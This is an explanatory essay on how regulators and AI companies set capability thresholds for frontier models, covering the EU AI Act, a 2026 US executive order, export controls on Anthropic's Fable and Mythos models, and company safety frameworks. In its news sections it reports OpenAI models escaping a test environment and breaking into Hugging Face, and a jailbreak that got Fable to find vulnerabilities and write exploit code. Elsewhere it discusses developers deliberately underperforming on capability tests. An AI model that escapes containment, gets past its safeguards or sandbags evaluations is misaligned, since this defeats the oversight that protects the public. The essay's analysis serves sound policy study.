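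Suppose the developer of a hypothetical language model, Plover, plans to train it with an inefficient method, using 2.0 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about as much compute, and the developer expects Plover to be about as good. The developer notifies the Commission before training and includes forecasts that Plover will perform far worse than the current leading models. This is a good case for rebutting the presumption, since the compute is only twice the threshold and the predicted scores are low. But submitting the arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties, which stop only when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the arguments. If the developer later improves Plover substantially, it has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

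Another company trains a model called Swift on a larger model's answers, and has it use a lot of computation to answer each question. Swift took only 4 × 10^24 operations to train but performs as well as the best models on sale. By the wording of Article 51, Swift is in the class from the day it reaches that level. But the Commission may not find out, because under its own guidelines a developer currently has to notify it only if the developer crosses the compute threshold or uses enough further compute to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that builds a highly capable model from scratch with little compute has no duty to notify, even though capability is the legal test. The Commission could change this by adopting other benchmarks.

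If Swift's developer had also trained the larger model, the Commission might treat the two as one model and count the compute for both, which would close part of the gap that distillation leaves in SB 53. The guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. They also mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another starts.

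### Designation below the line

The designation route exists for models like Swift, and the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it uses it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. As enacted in 2024, the annex also lists the types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a model partly because it is popular, even if other models are more capable.

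The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts it appointed in June 2026, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or that it "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. After an alert, the Commission can use its investigative powers. Because the second ground doesn't depend on how a model compares with its rivals, the panel can at least prompt an inquiry into a dangerous model that is far behind the frontier.

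A designated model enters the class when the Commission informs its developer. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, but must give new reasons each time.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, because it gives uplift at certain stages of making a biological weapon. ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The Act is awkward to apply to narrow but dangerous models like this. ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, but the Commission's rough guide is based on language, images or video, and its examples exclude models built only for tasks like forecasting the weather. The Commission would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose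 models, and skill at modelling proteins isn't obviously equivalent, even if it is more dangerous.

As of late November 2026, there was no public report that the Commission had designated any model under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it did designate ChatGPT that year, but as a very large online search engine under that act, which is a separate law for online platforms. It is unclear whether any developer has rebutted the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but if a rebuttal succeeded, the model would be left off the list with nothing to show that there had been a rebuttal.

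### Changing the threshold and testing capability directly

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks by delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission writes itself and that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block within a few months. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold. The official in the proposed FRONTIER Act could only raise it, and California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. As of July 2026, the EU threshold was still 10^25.

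Adding a capability benchmark would do more to make the legal test usable. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published outside studies on how to do this, though they don't represent the Commission's position. The most relevant, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes combining test results into a single score. Models that do well on one general test tend to do well on others, so one score can capture most of the difference between models. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, determines how much weight each test gets. The regulator would then pick a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

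In a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the tests are MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The reference model scores 80, 70, 75 and 90:

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78

A new model with 76, 74, 85 and 92 gets 80.4. It is above the threshold even though its knowledge score is lower.

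This would be close to a rule in Kaplow's sense, and a developer could apply it as soon as the model was finished. The regulator would still have to choose the reference model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the series in which the proposal appeared, describes this choice as a legal and policy decision as much as a technical one. Picking last month's best model would cover very few developers, while picking one from two years ago might cover dozens.

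Under the proposal, a group of experts would choose the tests, which would be updated every six months. Even that may be too slow, since leading models had nearly solved HumanEval, a test from 2021, by 2024. Developers near the threshold would also have a reason to make their models score badly on purpose, which they don't have with ordinary benchmarks. None of the four tests measures a danger directly. A high score in competition mathematics makes it more likely that a model can also help plan a cyberattack, but the score is still a proxy, though a closer one than compute.

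According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a study in the same series suggests using a model's reach, meaning the number of people who use it, as a key indicator of systemic risk. Reach fits the part of Article 3(65) about a model's effect on the market, but a regulator can't measure it until after release.

A third approach would test for the dangers themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that grades 18 models on four systemic risks, using 1,188 items from 19 existing safety benchmarks. Some items are unchanged, some are reworded with the same intent, and some are turned into longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Users can change the grades by switching between a model's average and worst results or by adjusting how much its general capability counts. That flexibility helps in understanding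 a model, but a regulator who wanted a legal threshold would have to settle those choices first, and somebody would challenge each one.

### A frontier that moves

The guidelines state that the level of capability that counts as high-impact will rise as the best models improve. This is useful for a threshold that determines which models the law covers, because lawmakers don't have to list every dangerous ability in advance and the number of covered models stays fairly small.

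But the frontier can move without any change in the danger. Suppose a model that is among the best in the world in 2026 can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A new model with the same ability in 2028 might be well behind the leaders, and its developer would have a good argument for rebutting the presumption, even though the weapon would be just as deadly. Society might have better defences by then, but the definition doesn't depend on them. Conversely, if progress stalled for several years, smaller companies would catch up and more models would match the leaders, so the class would grow although nothing new had become possible.

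Article 3(64) also doesn't specify how far behind the most advanced models a model can be and still qualify. Read literally, "match or exceed" could cover only the single best model. Under the guidelines, the test is more loosely whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, and the Commission judges how far behind it can be. Other definitions set this margin as a length of time. The Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", a definition that Rijo quotes in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The model can do so on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses performance that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

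To compare them, suppose the best widely available model scores 60 points on a general test in January 2026, 70 in July 2026 and 80 from January 2027 on. Two companies later release models that score 65.

| Definition | 65-point model released in February 2027 | 65-point model released in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Probably not: 15 points below the best | Probably not |
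| Frontier Model Forum | Yes: beats the only leading model at least 12 months old (60 points) | No: the 70-point model is now 13 months old |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yes: about 7 months behind | No: about 13 months behind |

The two time-based definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a company doesn't widely release its best model. If a company had a 70-point model in December 2025 and never released it widely, the Forum's definition would ignore it. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, the February model would be 14 months behind if the unreleased one counts as the state of the art. The Forum's version is easier to apply in law, because a developer can look up which models have been on sale for a year but not which unreleased models its competitors have.

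A time lag makes the boundary clearer and covers more models than the AI Act's wording, and a one-year lag spans a wider range of capabilities when progress is fast. The main problem remains that the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. If a model that scores 65 points can help someone build a weapon in February, it can still do so in August, even if the threshold has risen above 65 by then.

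### Risk tiers under the Code of Practice

A developer can still release a model in this class, but Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, has each developer decide that for itself.

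The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the best-known company that refused to sign. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information. The Code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

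Commitment 4 of the Code requires the developer to define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, although the developer can add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level its model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use another criterion but must justify it. The developer must also explain how it will decide whether the risk at a given tier is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the developer must take steps such as adding safeguards, delaying the release or withdrawing the model, and can go ahead only once the risk is acceptable.

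A company might, for example, define three tiers for biological weapons. At the lowest tier, a model gives a novice no more help than a search engine. At the middle tier, it helps with some difficult steps, and the company accepts the risk only with filters and strong protection of the parameters. At the highest tier, it can guide a novice through the whole process, and the company considers none of its existing safeguards good enough. If the company's current model is at the middle tier, the highest tier is an intervention trigger it has committed to in advance. These tiers work much like the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, except that a regulator can now ask about them.

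The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should be, so two companies can put the same model in different tiers, or accept different risks at the same tier. Ansari cites a critique by Carey that the Act "delegates critical risk-definition tasks to private actors". That description is fair, although the companies have to justify their choices, and common limits would have required an agreement on acceptable risk that nobody has reached yet.

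Commitment 8 of the Code also requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that that management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for this, because the Code's wording needed clarification.

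### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The package didn't change the dates for general-purpose models, and the Commission's copies of Articles 51 and 52 show no amendments.

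Christoph describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office would normally use in order. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if needed. Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office can open a dialogue with the developer before using Article 93, and if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

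A withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. Neither would achieve much once a developer has published the parameters and thousands of people have downloaded them.

No capability automatically triggers any of this. The Commission must first decide that a developer has broken the rules or that a model poses a serious systemic risk. In doing so it applies a standard, in the sense used earlier, so a company can predict the decision only roughly, from its own risk tiers and what the Commission has told it. The AI Office may also struggle to make such decisions well. Christoph calls it badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models.

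The Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act in August 2026, when it asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and training, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

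These incidents also raise the question of whether the Act covers models before release, which neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold can settle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that are never released. The guidelines partly support this, because they start a model's lifecycle at its main training run and expect developers to manage systemic risk from then on. But if the exclusion applies, the developer of even the world's most capable model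 could have no duties under the Act for that model until they put it on the market.

Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed as a result. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and test results.

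## The US executive order of June 2026: models covered for their cyber capabilities

The European Commission has so far used its enforcement powers mostly to ask companies for information. The US government moved much faster in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after their release. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that covers AI models based on their ability to attack computer systems and doesn't mention compute. The agencies hadn't finished writing the order's threshold, so it played no part in the decision.

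### The wording of the order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" without a definition that a developer could apply. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The NSA does electronic spying and codebreaking, and CISA protects civilian networks. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

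Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, this one covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was bad at hacking would never meet its definition. The order also lacks the interim compute threshold that Biden's had, so the definition applied to no model until the agencies had finished their work.

Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to give defenders, such as banks and hospitals, time to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals get the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

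The 30 days of testing come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. Suppose a company has a new model called Dunlin, thinks it is good at hacking, and asks the government to check. The NSA's director finds that Dunlin is covered, officials test it for 30 days, and selected hospitals and software companies then use it for six weeks before it goes on general sale. The public waits 72 days after the finding, and the order limits only the first 30. It sets no deadline for the finding itself, but it also has no penalty for a company that skips the procedure.

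Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for such a requirement, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the order's promises.

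### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and was only for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a binding order. Anthropic now needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).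 Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That reason concerns who might use the models, and doesn't specify what they could do that other models couldn't. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

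The background was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the claim is specific and easy to check.

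The administration's account is mostly about trust. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Many security professionals disagreed with the restrictions, and more than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift them (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

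On June 18, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. With a published threshold, the members would already have had most of the answers.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of "trusted partners", which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later, the department dropped the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported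 that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear what standard Fable failed on June 12 and met on June 30.

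The episode also shows a limit of capability thresholds. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities, so a test without safeguards would put them in the same class, but the dispute in June was about how well Fable's safeguards held. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. Governments could use such a scale alongside a capability threshold, though they may not want to use one that the companies wrote.

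### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

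OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout. On June 26 it announced three versions of the model and gave about 20 companies access, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI would suggest names and the government would give feedback.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version of the model, did not cross the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities, "Critical," which is above the "High" threshold described earlier. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. On another test it was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos. OpenAI and the government could both be right, since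 a model below a company's highest threshold can still be dangerous enough to justify a short delay. But OpenAI had published a description of its result, while the only public account of the government's case was two words from an anonymous source.

The limited release also covered the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, an earlier model. All three new versions had improved at cyber tasks, which may have been a reason to hold them all back, but "Mythos-like" fits Sol much better than Terra.

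CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the models went on general sale on July 9. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but Fortune (2026) notes that he didn't specify them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the models safer.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
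| Form of restriction | Binding export-control letter | The same letter | Request from the White House |
| Reason given | Use by foreign military intelligence | Use by foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody | Nobody for two weeks, then selected US organisations | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length | 19 days, June 12 to July 1 | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days, June 26 to July 9 |
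| What changed before it ended | New classifier, promises of earlier access | The same promises | Further tests and unspecified changes |

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't reveal the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials presented the final version to selected companies the next day and didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so some of the companies that are supposed to follow it have to rely on memory.

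Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If officials measure it against the best current models, the threshold will rise as those models improve, as the EU's does.

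The framework covers only closed-source models, a condition that the order does not contain, so its definition is narrower than a pure capability test. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers can only send it requests. The developer of an open model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. In the same article, Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, correctly points out that a voluntary scheme would not have worked on Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 anyway, but the exclusion also covers American open models. An open model that can hack as well as Mythos would therefore escape review, although it is harder to control after release than a closed one.

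The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release. OpenAI's models caused such an incident in July when they broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a review of the finished product would have come too late to help.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. There is still a decent case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A high score brings a delay, so developers have the same reason to score badly on purpose as they would under the benchmark proposed for the EU. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail or refuse those tasks while it stayed just as good at similar ones.

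A realistic hacking test also needs realistic targets. If the NSA used flaws that nobody had fixed yet, or methods from its own operations, publishing the test would directly help attackers and show foreign governments what the agency knows. Those governments might even use a passing score to identify models worth stealing.

These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the government has kept almost everything else secret too. The NSA could describe the ability that concerns it, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used browser and building a complete attack from it, without releasing any test items. Developers might aim to keep their models just below the described ability, but training around a general description is much harder than training around a known set of tasks.

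The framework's secrecy is hardest on smaller companies. A large laboratory with staff in Washington can ask whether its model is covered, and the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A start-up that has never seen the framework may not know to ask. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not take part, which would leave gaps in the government's coverage. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar complaint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called the framework a rulebook that doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

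Outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats competitors equally. Anthropic received a binding order and lost all users of the two models, while OpenAI received a request and kept some customers. The difference could be innocent, since Fable was already on sale, too late for a staggered launch, and OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials for weeks. But earlier in the year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so people were bound to suspect retaliation. Outsiders could test that suspicion if the government had a public standard and published at least a summary of each model's results.

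The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different weakness: the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside could tell if the tests were bad. The article proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. They would assess the evaluations, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would add some time and cost but allow outside checking without making the tests public.

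According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still didn't know as of October which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

### Voluntary testing or a licence

Critics from different political camps argue that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who describes a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who describes an "informal" one without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only and wants Congress to step in.

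The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. After reports that it had given OpenAI such permission, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official pointed to the order's clause on mandatory licensing and described the testing as voluntary.

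This answer is accurate about the order and probably accurate about OpenAI's legal position, but it is wrong about Anthropic, which needed a licence for 18 days. It also leaves out how Anthropic's case affected OpenAI's. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview while Fable was still offline. It had just seen its main competitor lose its best products, which gave it a strong reason to accept the request. OpenAI said it saw the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", but that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

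Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes the irony that many AI safety advocates, Anthropic included, have long wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. They object mainly to how the government did it. A licensing law would normally provide published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which companies have here.

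The legal basis is also shaky. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. If the courts rejected the government's legal theory, a company could refuse the next request at much less risk. California's 2026 proposals would instead put a shutdown power in statute.

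### Speed and predictability

The government showed that it could act quickly on a capability. Commerce restricted Fable within three days and reversed that decision 18 days later. A new ability to hack can matter within days, so this speed is an advantage over waiting for a legislature to revise a compute threshold.

But the speed came from the discretion of a few officials and didn't require a capability threshold. That discretion also made government action much less predictable. Anthropic's statement of June 12 says the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic therefore had reason to think it had done enough, but it still received the letter. Under the June order, a developer can at least ask before release whether its model is covered.

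Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could restore some predictability within export law by publishing a control once it knows which technical features worry it. The control would go in an existing category for new technologies, and every developer would see the same threshold. This would take longer than sending a letter to one company, so the department would probably want to keep letters for emergencies.

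On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments about how they manage risk. Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general, without changing the legal definition.

The Accord's deadlines came later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These duties apply to companies whether or not a model meets the NSA's threshold, so they could catch problems that arise before release, but they don't clarify where that threshold is. Because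 the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the minimum standards are due, the auditors may at first have to work with whatever standards each company has set for itself.

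## The biological weapons threshold in company safety frameworks

Outside auditors will find those company standards mainly in safety frameworks, documents in which AI developers list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will add once a model has them. Nearly every list includes help with biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have also run controlled trials of this capability, comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one, so it is a good case for showing how a policy's wording is turned into a test.

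### The if-then form

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted a way to handle risks that don't exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly. It therefore promised to add specified safeguards before going ahead with any model that reached a specified capability. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), called this a public commitment and applied it to training as well as release.

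The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 let the company release a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the model met neither condition, so the company had to treat it as if it had.

Frameworks of this kind spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. In 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common type of threshold in these frameworks.

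The Seoul text had no penalties, and it let each company choose its own thresholds, as SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice still do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give companies more definite guidance. It advised them to compare the risk with and without the model, leave a margin for error in both the risk estimate and the safeguards, and involve outsiders in setting thresholds. It also urged them to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because solid data could come only after the harm had occurred.

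Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if others don't. It cites a collective action problem, in which if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but every signatory of the Seoul commitments could make it, and if they all did, the commitments would bind nobody.

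Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) weakened the biological threshold less than others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to maintaining at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

### Three companies' wording

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 makes a similar division between "High" and "Critical" levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

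| Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Baseline in the wording | To do what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, protection of the parameters |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Develop and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
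| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known threat | Safeguards before release, stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the AI system working without people | None | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | None | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Release only after an internal review accepts the safety case |

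Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar. A model meets Anthropic's if it can "significantly help" such people, and OpenAI's if it can give them "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help they couldn't have got otherwise. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, as its cyberattack threshold does. A model that gave a small amount of help to a very large number of people could meet Google DeepMind's threshold without meeting the other two.

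If a company compares each new model with whatever is already available, including last year's models, each step may look small even though the total help has become large. Using a baseline from a fixed year prevents this. OpenAI's baseline year is 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's is 2023, when GPT-4 was already available, so Anthropic's comparison starts from a slightly higher level of help.

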